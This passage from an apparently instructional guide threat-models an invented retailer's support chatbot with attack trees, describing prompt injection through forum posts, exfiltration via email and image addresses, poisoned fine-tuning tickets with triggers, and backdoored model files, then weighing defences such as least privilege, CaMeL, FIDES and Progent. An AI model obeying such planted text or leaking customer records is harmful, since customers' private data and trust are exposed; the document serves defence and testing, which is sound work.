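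The timeline also shows which part of an attack is fast. The coding agent may need only seconds, but the bug report could have been public for weeks. Defenders can inspect the report during that time, even if they can't react once the agent has started.

### When poisoning comes months before use

Other attacks are slow. Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who poisons a public web page and waits for a system to retrieve it. They treat the stages of a model's life as security boundaries as well as periods in time. This helps when an attack has long gaps between its steps, because the remedy changes each time the data crosses a boundary.

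Suppose a dishonest customer gets a poisoned ticket into the retailer's archive on 5 January. The fine-tuning job uses it on 1 April, the new model goes live a week later, and the customer types the trigger on 20 June. Before 1 April, deleting the ticket is enough. After that, the model may have learned to respond to the trigger, so the team has to withdraw the model or retrain it without the ticket. A real attack would probably need many such tickets.

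The attack takes 166 days from the ticket to the trigger. If the retailer keeps its logs for only 90 days, the record of who created the ticket disappears on 5 April, more than two months before anything visibly goes wrong. The retailer should keep each ticket's provenance record for at least as long as any model trained on it is in use. The team should also write down who is responsible for the ticket archive, the fine-tuning job and the live server, because the people who notice strange answers in June may never have seen the ticket.

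## Choosing where to break the chain

A timeline shows when the retailer could stop one attack. To stop every known attack in its tree, the retailer needs to remove a cut, a set of leaves that includes at least one from each of the eleven minimal attack sets.

### Working out the cuts

{X} has only one leaf, so every cut contains X. Every cut must also contain E or F to break {E, F}. Nine sets remain.

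Three of them are {P, C}, {P, d1} and {P, d2}. If the retailer can't rule out a poisoned model (P), it has to remove C, d1 and d2 to stop these three. The same is true if it can't rule out a replaced model (R). Removing C, d1 and d2 also stops the rest of the nine attacks, since each contains one of those leaves.

If the retailer removes P and R instead, {a1, B, C}, {a2, B, d1} and {a2, B, d2} remain. All three contain B, so removing B as well stops them. The nine sets therefore have two cuts with three leaves, {C, d1, d2} and {B, P, R}. The other cuts are larger and less practical. For example, {P, R, a1, a2} would mean refusing both customers' messages and forum posts.

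| Leaves removed | Attack sets that remain |
|---|---|
| d1 | {a1, B, C}, {P, C}, {R, C}, {a2, B, d2}, {P, d2}, {R, d2}, {E, F}, {X} |
| d1, d2 | {a1, B, C}, {P, C}, {R, C}, {E, F}, {X} |
| C, d1, d2 | {E, F}, {X} |
| B, P, R | {E, F}, {X} |
| C, d1, d2, E, X | None |

Suppose the retailer hears about a chatbot that emailed out customers' records, and restricts only the email tool (d1). Eight of the eleven attacks still work. The scammer can keep the same forum post and change its last sentence so that the model writes the records into an image address instead of an email. A dishonest customer who reads other people's records in the chat doesn't need email. The fix is still worth making, but it would be wrong to say it removes three elevenths of the risk, because attackers can switch to another route.

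### Two cuts of equal size

C, d1, d2, B, P and R each appear in three attack sets, so the team can't choose between them by counting the attacks each removal stops. The two cuts differ in what the retailer would have to achieve.

Engineers remove C by changing the lookup tool's permissions, d1 by changing the email tool's permissions, and d2 by changing the chat page's rule for images. All three are enforced controls, and engineers can test them by trying to look up another customer, email a stranger and load an outside image.

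To remove B, P and R, the retailer would need a model that never obeys planted text, has no backdoor and is certainly the one the team approved. Signing model files helps only with the last. No amount of testing can prove the first two, because an attacker may use a wording or trigger that nobody tried.

The retailer should therefore choose {C, d1, d2} and add X. It should also add E, because removing F would mean closing the chat. Work on B, P and R is still useful as a second layer and also reduces harms outside this tree, such as bad advice about a router.

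### Comparing the controls

The team can now compare specific controls. The entries below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Control | Attack sets it stops | Enforced? | What customers or staff lose | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups only for the logged-in customer (C) | 3 | Yes | Help with somebody else's order, such as a gift | The server confuses two sessions |
| Email only to the address on the account (d1) | 3 | Yes | Sending a receipt to an accountant | A fraudster changes the address first |
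| Images and links only from the retailer's site (d2) | 3 | Yes | Pictures from manufacturers' sites | A permitted address forwards requests elsewhere |
| Training only on made-up conversations (E) | 1 | Yes, for new models | Staff time for writing examples | An old model stays in the registry |
| Parameter files only, on a machine without database or internet access (X) | 1 | Yes | Some convenience for engineers | Somebody opens a file on a laptop |
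| A filter for injected instructions (B) | None for certain, but it hinders 3 | No | Some genuine forum posts | The attacker finds a new wording |

The filter may cost more than the permission changes, because the retailer has to run it on every conversation and review its mistakes. It is also the least certain to stop an attack. A second filter might add little if it misses the same attacks as the first.

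Enforced controls can share a weakness too. If one program on the live server makes all three checks, a single bug or an engineer with administrator rights can disable C, d1 and d2 together. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The retailer would then check lookups in the database, recipients in the mail server and images in the customer's browser. An engineer who replaces the model would have to get past separate systems, preferably with different administrators.

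The team should also consider whether it could repair the damage if a control failed. It makes sense to spend more on a reliable control where the damage would be permanent, as with a leak of customers' addresses, than where the team could recover, for example by replacing a bad model with an earlier version.

### Putting the permissions into practice

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs for its task. At present the model supplies a customer number to the lookup tool. The new design removes that input. Instead, the server takes the customer's number from the login session and requests a short-lived credential that the database accepts only for that customer's records. Even a manipulated model then has no way to give the tool another customer's number and retrieve their orders.

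The email tool works similarly. The model writes the message, and the mail server fills in the address from the customer's account. A customer who wants a receipt to go to an accountant can add the accountant's address on the account page, but must confirm it with their password. This restores most of the lost function without letting the model choose a recipient.

For the chat page, the retailer can send the browser a content security policy, a list of addresses from which the page may load images and other material. The list should be very short, because EchoLeak got its data out through an approved service that would fetch content from any address. The server should also remove outside links before it displays an answer. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison notes that a link can carry stolen data just as an image can, although the user has to click it. The team can treat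 links as a variant of d2 and block both with the same rule.

X needs a different arrangement, since code hidden in a model's files doesn't have to go through the tools. The retailer can run the model on a separate machine that has no database password or internet connection and exchanges only text with the main server. Malicious code could then do roughly what a replaced model could, which the other permissions already limit. But the code would still have access to every conversation that passes through the machine, so it could save one customer's details and put them into another customer's answer. The retailer therefore still needs its rules against scripts and unsafe file formats.

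### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A team without time to draw a tree can check for Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The retailer's assistant has all three, because it reads customer records and forum posts and can send email. Willison recommends avoiding the combination, and he distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. When researchers reported leaks caused by this combination, companies usually fixed them by blocking the channel that carried the data out, which corresponds to removing d1 and d2.

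Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

(Meta's letters don't refer to the leaves of the retailer's tree.) An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's rule is broader than the trifecta because "changes state" covers harm other than data theft, such as deleting a file or making a payment.

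To follow the rule, the retailer can stop retrieving forum posts, remove the assistant's access to customer records, or restrict the emails and images it outputs. Removing forum posts would still leave customers' own messages as untrusted input. Removing the records would stop the assistant from answering questions about orders. Restricting emails and images would remove the least functionality.

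But suppose the retailer restricts email and images and forgets the lookup tool. The assistant seems to follow the rule, yet a dishonest customer can still use it to look up other people's records and read them in the chat. Willison and Meta both have in mind an outsider who attacks the user, but in {a1, B, C} the user is the attacker. The team would notice the problem only if it counted the chat answer as external communication.

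An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. A browsing agent with no access to private data can still send spam or repeat false information. Meta says its rule doesn't cover these harms, excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also applies to one session at a time, so a team whose agent has long-term memory has to consider what an entry an attacker plants in one session could do in a later one with different permissions.

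### How CaMeL separates plans from untrusted text

Fixed recipients work for a support assistant but not for a personal assistant that has to write to anybody its owner names. CaMeL, a design from 2025, gives such an agent more freedom while keeping untrusted text away from its decisions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one with authority and one without. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one model writes a program for the task and another handles untrusted data. If the retailer used CaMeL, it would answer a question about a router like this:

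1. The planning model reads the customer's question and the tool descriptions, but no forum posts. It writes a short program that searches the retrieval store, has the second model write an answer from the results and displays the answer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program step by step, performs the search and stores the passages in a variable. The planning model never sees them.
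3. The second model reads the passages and writes the answer. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each tool request, it checks this information against the security policies that the developers wrote.

A planted post can contain an instruction for the second model to email the customer's records to a scammer, but that model can't send email and the program has no step for sending that email. The post can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program includes "email the customer if their router has been recalled", a false recall notice can trigger that email.

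The post can also affect what the second model writes. Suppose the program gives that model the customer's order history along with the forum posts so that it can tailor its answer. The post can then lead the model to put the order history into an image address, which the plan will display exactly as written. To stop this, the retailer still needs a policy for the display step, which amounts to closing d2.

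CaMeL treats the user's instructions as trusted, so its separation doesn't stop a dishonest customer from asking for someone else's record. A poisoned planning model could also write the malicious step into the program. The retailer should change permissions first, because three ordinary permission changes stop nine attack sets, while separation and a display policy would stop two, {a2, B, d1} and {a2, B, d2}.

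Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model. Under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks without a successful injection of the kind it was designed to prevent. The undefended system completed 84%, so the added security reduced task completion by seven percentage points. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

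The loss can be larger. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL in each agent, task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any tool's output, so the researchers had to add descriptions of the output formats to get reasonable results.

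### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent in a group separately with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues show this with a request to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicants' details from a database, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

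The database agent and the coordinator correctly treat the planted text as data that their planning models never read. The coordinator then puts the summary containing that text into an ordinary sentence asking the third agent to send it. The third agent treats the whole sentence as its user's instructions, so its planning model reads the planted text and adds an email to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted as it passes between agents.

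Multi-CaMeL gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. This separation resembles parameterised queries in SQL, but it protects only the planning model.

They tested the solution with 949 attack cases per model, adapted from AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Every success against the separately protected agents involved boundary laundering. One of the researchers also helped design CaMeL, so he had no obvious interest in exaggerating this weakness. But the attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, which the researchers warn does not show general immunity. The design argument is therefore stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL than the zero success rate. If the retailer adds an agent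 that approves refunds, the support assistant should send it an order number and an amount in separate fields instead of a written summary.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's record of where data came from is a form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and updates them as the system combines the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. Integrity is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality can be a list of permitted readers. When a model processes two pieces of data, x and y, the labels combine like this:

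`T ⊔ U = U`

`readers(x ⊔ y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)`

When two pieces of data are combined, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both may read it. Suppose the assistant's context contains a customer's order history, which the customer and support staff may read, and a forum post, which anyone may read. Whatever the model writes is untrusted because the forum post is, and only the customer and support staff may read it. If a policy requires every email recipient to be a permitted reader, the software can allow an email to the customer and block one to a scammer without having to recognise the attack.

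Labels spread, so the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains. If an agent mustn't act on untrusted text, reading one public web page could leave it unable to do anything important for the rest of the session.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, stores a tool's result in a variable if adding it to the context would change the context's label. When the planning model needs information from the variable, a separate model without tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker may still cause a wrong answer, but can't fit an instruction into a yes or no.

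FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Without policy checks, practical attacks worked against every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding the text isn't enough. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Stronger models seem to cope better with the restrictions, as they did in the CaMeL tests.

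The initial labels also have to be correct. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES treats data as trusted when someone forgets to label it. The retailer could easily label its whole customer database "trusted" and overlook the delivery notes, which customers write. Labels can also miss indirect leaks. If a program fails only when a customer's order history contains a certain product, anyone who can observe the failure learns that the customer ordered it, without receiving any labelled data. CaMeL's designers demonstrated a leak of this kind in their own system.

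### Checking each tool request with Progent

A team that doesn't want to rebuild its agent can put a check between the agent and its tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules that specify which tools the agent may use and with which inputs. One rule allows the agent to send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any request that no rule allows.

In one example, Alice asks her agent to carry out a to-do list she received by email. A model uses her request to write the first rules, which allow the agent only to find that email. The list includes posting a summary of her recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs more permissions. But one of those emails contains an instruction to forward her inbox to an attacker, which would also require more permissions.

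Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to compare the old and new rules. New rules that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but any that add permissions need approval. An attacker who fools the model that writes the rules therefore can't add a permission without approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another set of tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules, and the researchers automatically approved every added permission to imitate a careless user. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that only steer the agent towards another legitimate hotel. When a careful person reviewed the rules and the added permissions, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

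These attacks were mostly fixed in advance, and adaptive attackers have broken other defences that looked just as good in fixed tests. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack aimed at the model that writes its rules. The planted text described the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step. Progent still stopped most attacks, and the adaptive attack did no better than the ordinary one.

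This is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent was a small, openly available model, and the researchers tried only one attack template, whose less urgent wording may have made it less persuasive to the agent. They didn't try attacks that use only actions the rules permit. The results are preliminary and haven't been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company builds security tools on the same principle. The protected agent also completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected one, so a retailer using a similar model should measure that loss before adopting Progent.

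### Tasks that need untrusted text

The strongest practical argument against strict separation is that some tasks depend on outside text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to the calendar. The agent can't do this unless the sender's text influences its actions. Wang and colleagues found that defences which control an agent's actions sometimes refused such tasks early, and could use up to three times as much computing as an unprotected agent.

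A team can often keep a task by limiting what the agent can do to complete it. The calendar agent could add a private entry that its owner can delete, but not invite other people or attach files. A malicious email could then create a false appointment, which is annoying but easy to correct. If the task were "pay the invoices in my inbox", the agent could pay only known suppliers, up to a fixed amount. Some useful payments would fall outside those limits, and a person would have to decide on them.

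The support assistant loses little functionality by comparison, because it needs forum posts to give advice, not to decide whose record to read or where to send an email.

### Making approvals more than a routine

Human approval works only if the person notices the bad request. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they approve them without thinking. Suppose the retailer's assistant sends 2,000 emails a day. Checking each for ten seconds would take a member of staff about five and a half hours. If one email a month is malicious, few people would stay alert enough to catch it among around 60,000 harmless ones.

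Staff review requests better when there are fewer of them, so the retailer can send email to the account address automatically and ask staff only about exceptions. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. The software should take these details from the tool request itself, because a manipulated model could falsely describe the email as "the receipt you asked for".

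Whether a confirmation step helps also depends on who reviews the action. A victim might notice that their order history is about to go to a strange address, but a dishonest customer would approve the lookup of somebody else's record. Asking the user to confirm therefore does nothing to stop {a1, B, C}, and the server has to refuse the lookup.

### Harm through permitted channels

Restricting a channel doesn't make everything sent through it safe. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can still leak data in a plausible message, even if it runs in an isolated environment. The retailer's fixed recipient prevents that leak, but the right customer could still receive a message containing a scammer's phone number. The email would come from the retailer's real address, which would make the fraud more convincing.

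The team can reduce this danger by having the assistant fill in templates. A delivery email would contain an order number, a date and the retailer's phone number, all taken from its database, with no free text from the model. Customers who want instructions for resetting a router can read them in the chat. But the chat remains a permitted channel, and a rule about recipients cannot block bad advice there while allowing good advice. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that affect only an agent's text.

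### Where detection and recovery take over

Even with the full cut in place, the retailer has to watch for wrong advice, fraud through permitted messages and attacks that nobody put in the tree. It also has to watch for engineers or intruders who can change the permissions, and for anyone using a stolen password to copy the customer database.

Blocked actions are useful evidence, so when the server removes an outside image address from an answer, it should record the address and the forum posts in the context. Staff can use a single record to find the malicious post before it reaches many more customers. Without the record, the restriction would still work, but the scammer could keep trying new wordings unnoticed.

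OpenAI divides incident response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It warns that stopping an agent doesn't cancel credentials the agent has already obtained, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The retailer therefore needs a way to turn off each tool and a way to cancel sessions. Staff also need to know who may use these controls overnight.

If records got out, the team would first switch off the route and remove the post or model responsible. It would then search saved answers and sent emails for the same address, work out which customers the leak affected and tell them. It could restore the assistant from an approved model and a clean copy of the retrieval store. The customers' addresses would stay exposed, so the team would also warn them about likely fraud and help them deal with it.

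## Testing, reviewing and updating the threat model

The retailer's team has chosen its controls and now has to find out whether it did a good job. The tree doesn't show this, because a leaf marked "removed" only records what somebody intended. The team should rewrite each leaf and control as a claim that a test could disprove, and name a person who will act if the claim turns out to be false.

### A claim, a test and an owner for every leaf

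These three rows from the retailer's record are invented:

| Claim | Test | Owner | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: a session can read only the logged-in customer's records | From one test customer's session, request 40 other test customers' records, through the tool and directly from the database | Head of web engineering | 14 September | Held: the database refused all 40 and returned the customer's own record |
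| B: no forum text in the test set makes the model request an outside email in more than 1 of 20 runs | Run 60 new texts 20 times each on the version about to go live | Head of the assistant team | 15 September | Failed: one text worked in 7 of 20 runs |
| E: every conversation in the next fine-tuning round is made up and has a known author | A program checks each author and hash, and searches for real customers' addresses and phone numbers | Data manager | 16 September | Failed: 4 of 3,000 had no author. Held after staff removed them |

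The claim about C is absolute, so a single stranger's record would disprove it. The claim about B needs a threshold and a named set of texts, because a model's behaviour varies. If the claim about B fails, the route to customer records stays closed, because the team already assumes that B succeeds and has closed C, d1 and d2. But the failure is a good reason to delay the new version, which might also give worse advice. The claim about E is about where the data came from, which nobody could establish by questioning the finished model.

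The owner of a claim should be someone who can change what the claim describes. A security analyst who can't alter the database's permissions can run the test for C but shouldn't own it. Along with the date, the team should record which versions of the model, prompt and tools it tested.

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. A broken lookup tool would refuse all 40 forbidden requests, so the test for C includes a request for the customer's own record. The team should run each new test against the old, unrestricted design too, where the attack ought to succeed.

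This precaution matters even more if a language model writes the tests. *STAF* (Khule, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns attack trees for cars into test scripts with setup instructions and expected outcomes. With GPT-4.1, the system wrote 60 tests, but only 22 were unique. The researchers also rated three scripts from each configuration on whether they would run. GPT-4.1's scripts scored 9 out of 10, and DeepSeek V3's scored 0. Three scripts are a small sample, but a team that treats the lack of a reported success as a pass could conclude that a system withstood attacks that never ran.

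### Why a failed attack proves less than a missing route

If two skilled testers spend five days attacking the retailer's assistant and never obtain another customer's record, this shows only that those testers didn't find a method in that time, and an attacker can keep searching.

An engineer could instead use the new database permissions to show that the route doesn't exist. If six programs have accounts on the database and it holds nine tables, the engineer can check all 54 combinations of account and table. The conclusion holds for texts that nobody has written yet, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

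Such a proof still assumes that the server identifies the right customer at login, that the database software enforces its own rules, and that the settings the engineer read are the ones in use. A similar assumption failed in EchoLeak, where one of the approved addresses wasn't safe. But the team can list these assumptions and give each a test and an owner, which it can't do for every possible wording of an attack.

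Red-teaming is worthwhile because testers may find an attack route missing from the tree, and one successful attack disproves a claim of safety. If they don't succeed, the record should describe the effort, for example "two testers, five days, 400 attempts, full knowledge of the defences". Recording the system as "secure against prompt injection" would go far beyond what the test showed.

### Changes that reopen the threat model

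Messe and Shaked (2025) ask in *AADT* how anyone can be certain that a defence will keep working. Nobody can, so the team needs a list of changes that would make an old test result doubtful.

| Change | Branches to reopen | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | B, P, R, E and X | Success rates, training data, signatures and file formats |
| New system prompt or tool description | B | Success rates, and whether anyone has put a secret or a permission rule in the text |
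| New tool | C, d1 and d2, and a2 if the tool returns outside text | What it can read and where it can send data |
| New data source | a2 if the assistant retrieves it, P and E if the model trains on it | Who can write to it and whose details it contains |
| Changed permission | C, d1 or d2 for tools and the chat page, R for the registry, X for the machine that loads models | Which accounts gained access |
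| Memory between conversations | A new leaf beside a2, and C | Who can plant an entry and which sessions load it |
| Newly published attack | The leaves whose technique it uses | Whether it works on the current design |

If the checks on lookups, email and images run outside the model, the results for C, d1 and d2 stay valid when the model is replaced. This saves a lot of work every quarter and is another advantage of enforced controls.

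A new tool can affect more branches than its purpose suggests. Suppose the retailer lets the assistant open manufacturers' web pages to look up specifications. A web address can carry data, so the tool also provides a way to send data out, though people will probably think of it only as reading. Call this route d3, and call instructions planted on such a page a3. Even with C, d1, d2, E and X removed, four attacks now work: {a2, B, d3}, {a3, B, d3}, {P, d3} and {R, d3}. The team has to restrict which addresses the assistant can open before it releases the tool.

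The simplest way to catch these changes is to add "Which leaves does this affect?" to the form engineers already fill in before a release. The form won't catch changes outside the company, like the expired domain in the Agentforce attack, so each result also needs an expiry date, perhaps three months for a list of permitted addresses and a year for a rule that seldom changes.

### What a reviewer should look for

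The reviewer should be someone who didn't draw the tree. These checks find most of the ordinary faults:

- Missing assets. The reviewer follows one real conversation through the system and notes every place that keeps a copy of it. At the retailer, this would turn up the new records of blocked answers. They help staff to find malicious posts, but they may also contain the customer details that the model tried to leak, and the asset table doesn't include them.
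- Conventional attacks. For each root, the reviewer checks that the tree shows the routes that avoid the model, or names the document that covers them.
- Unsupported scores. Every rating needs a test, an incident or a written assumption that a reader can dispute, like those in the healthcare trees by Nagaraja and Bahsi.
- Duplicated controls. A control that appears beside three leaves is still one control. Where a tree shows two layers, the reviewer switches one off in a test system and sees whether the other still stops the attack.
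- Accepted risks without an owner. The retailer may reasonably accept that the assistant will sometimes give bad advice about routers. The record should name a manager with authority over the resulting losses, the reason and the date on which the decision expires. If that manager leaves, the risk needs a new owner.

A reviewer who finds nothing should still record which parts they examined, for the same reason that testers record their attempts.

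### Can people without technical training use the trees?

Managers need to understand the risks they accept. In *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) studied 102 undergraduates at Leiden University. Fifty-three were computer science students, while most of the other 49 studied law, governance or policy and had on average 2.5 months of programming experience. Both groups had the same 90-minute lecture on threat modelling, a quiz and a homework assignment.

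About nine in ten students in both the less technical group and the computer science group could identify a tree's root. On questions about leaves, the less technical group answered 40% correctly and the computer scientists 70%, which was the only significant difference in the quiz. Both groups did badly on levels of abstraction, meaning how general or specific each layer of a tree is. The less technical group answered 26% of those questions correctly and the computer scientists 37%.

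The students also reconstructed an attack tree from a written scenario based on it. Of 89 trees, 57 (64%) matched the original on seven counts, such as the number of attack steps and the number of AND links, and the share was almost the same in each group. The measure is lenient because a student could attach a step to the wrong parent without changing any of the counts. Across the assignment, some students gave steps two parents, mixed AND and OR under one node, attached several defences directly to one attack, or drew nodes with a single child. Mixing AND and OR can change which attacks the tree describes, but this error was rare. A single child does no harm.

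Schiele and Gadyatskaya's evidence suggests that people with little technical training do nearly as well with the trees as computer science students after a short lesson. Their broader conclusion, that the trees are highly effective for both groups, is generous given the quiz results. Of the 88 students, 77 agreed that the trees were useful for communication. The study didn't test whether either group could find the threats to an unfamiliar system, so the retailer should invite its managers to discuss the tree but not ask them to draw it alone.

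Wording probably matters too. An earlier study found a much larger advantage for computer scientists, and the researchers suggest that one reason is its use of labels such as `sshd_bof(1,2)`, whereas they chose quiz trees without jargon. "The chat page loads images from any address" is therefore a better label than "markdown exfiltration".

In a follow-up, *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability*, Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) had 38 students with little technical background describe attacks from news articles using attack-defence trees, attack graphs and a notation called CORAS. They found no significant difference in acceptability between the three kinds of diagram, though a study of 38 people could easily miss a moderate one. A company that already uses CORAS has no strong reason to switch.

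### Drafts written by language models

Drawing attack trees takes expert time, so several groups have tried to automate it. In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon Web Services system that reads an application's source code and uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write threats, attack trees and countermeasures. They tried it on seven sample applications, including a chatbot and a travel-booking service. It produced 100 trees, with about 240 steps per application, in roughly nine minutes and for about $8 each.

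Three language-model raters scored the results, and a fourth model could only confirm or lower their scores. The attack trees averaged 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good. The most common defects in the threat descriptions were exaggerated claims and components that the application didn't have. The researchers didn't measure how often the model invented things, and the published scores didn't depend on human review. A judge from another model family gave similar scores, but it could overlook the same mistakes as the original raters.

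The weakest part was matching each step to a technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. A separate program made the matches by comparing wording, and the raters accepted only 29% of them. For example, it labelled "an insider already holds database permissions" as "Serverless Execution". When the researchers asked Claude for the whole threat model in one request, including the technique names, the raters accepted 63%. That version cost $1.33 and had 87 steps instead of about 240, so it may cover less, but reviewers have fewer steps to check. Its trees scored slightly lower, at 0.59, but its threats and countermeasures scored higher.

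A careful reviewer would reject two details of the method. ThreatForest bases each step's probability of success partly on how closely the step's wording resembles a catalogue entry, but resemblance is no evidence that an attack would work. Leo and colleagues also define every path from the root to a leaf as a complete attack scenario, which overlooks AND links. Under that definition, the retailer's original tree would contain 14 attacks, but only the one ending in X would succeed without further steps.

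Other studies found different errors. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), models that sorted threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories often missed what an attack could lead to. They classed eavesdropping on a connection as information disclosure, but nearly always overlooked the spoofing and tampering that could follow. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), models invented categories, cited references that didn't exist and gave explanations that contradicted their own answers.

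The results are better for broad scenarios. In *Auspex* (2025), six of eight experts considered a model's threat scenarios realistic for their systems. *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran 320 trials with eight models on four well-known car hacks, after removing each hack from the reference material. The models could draft the overall course of an attack, but experts had to supply the technical details.

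The retailer could therefore use a model to look for omissions after the team has drawn its own tree. For each suggestion, the team should find the component on the diagram, work out which other steps the attack needs and write a test. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the checks take little effort. A model reading source code can also encounter instructions planted there, including one to leave out a threat.

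### What law, standards and guidance require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their protections must cover poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use.

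These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported that month. An assistant that answers questions about routers probably isn't high-risk, while a system that scores job applicants normally is. But if the retailer has EU customers, data protection law already requires it to secure their records and test its security measures regularly.

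Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, developers and operators should cover attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference in their threat modelling, review it regularly and repeat it when settings change. They should also treat a major update as a new model version and test its security again.

ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later a European Standard, EN 304 223, on the code. The word "shall" in a standard binds only companies that claim to follow the standard or must follow it under a contract or law. Under the AI Act, a standard creates a presumption of compliance only if the EU has listed it for that purpose, so a company with a high-risk system should check the list before relying on a standard.

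The US agency NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025. This voluntary guidance applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, to using AI for defence and to resisting attacks that use AI. The framework describes results, such as knowing which threats an organisation faces, and lets each organisation choose how to achieve them.

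None of these documents prescribes an attack tree. A company could meet their threat-modelling provisions with a well-kept table of threats, and a tree without tests or owners would be poor evidence of compliance.
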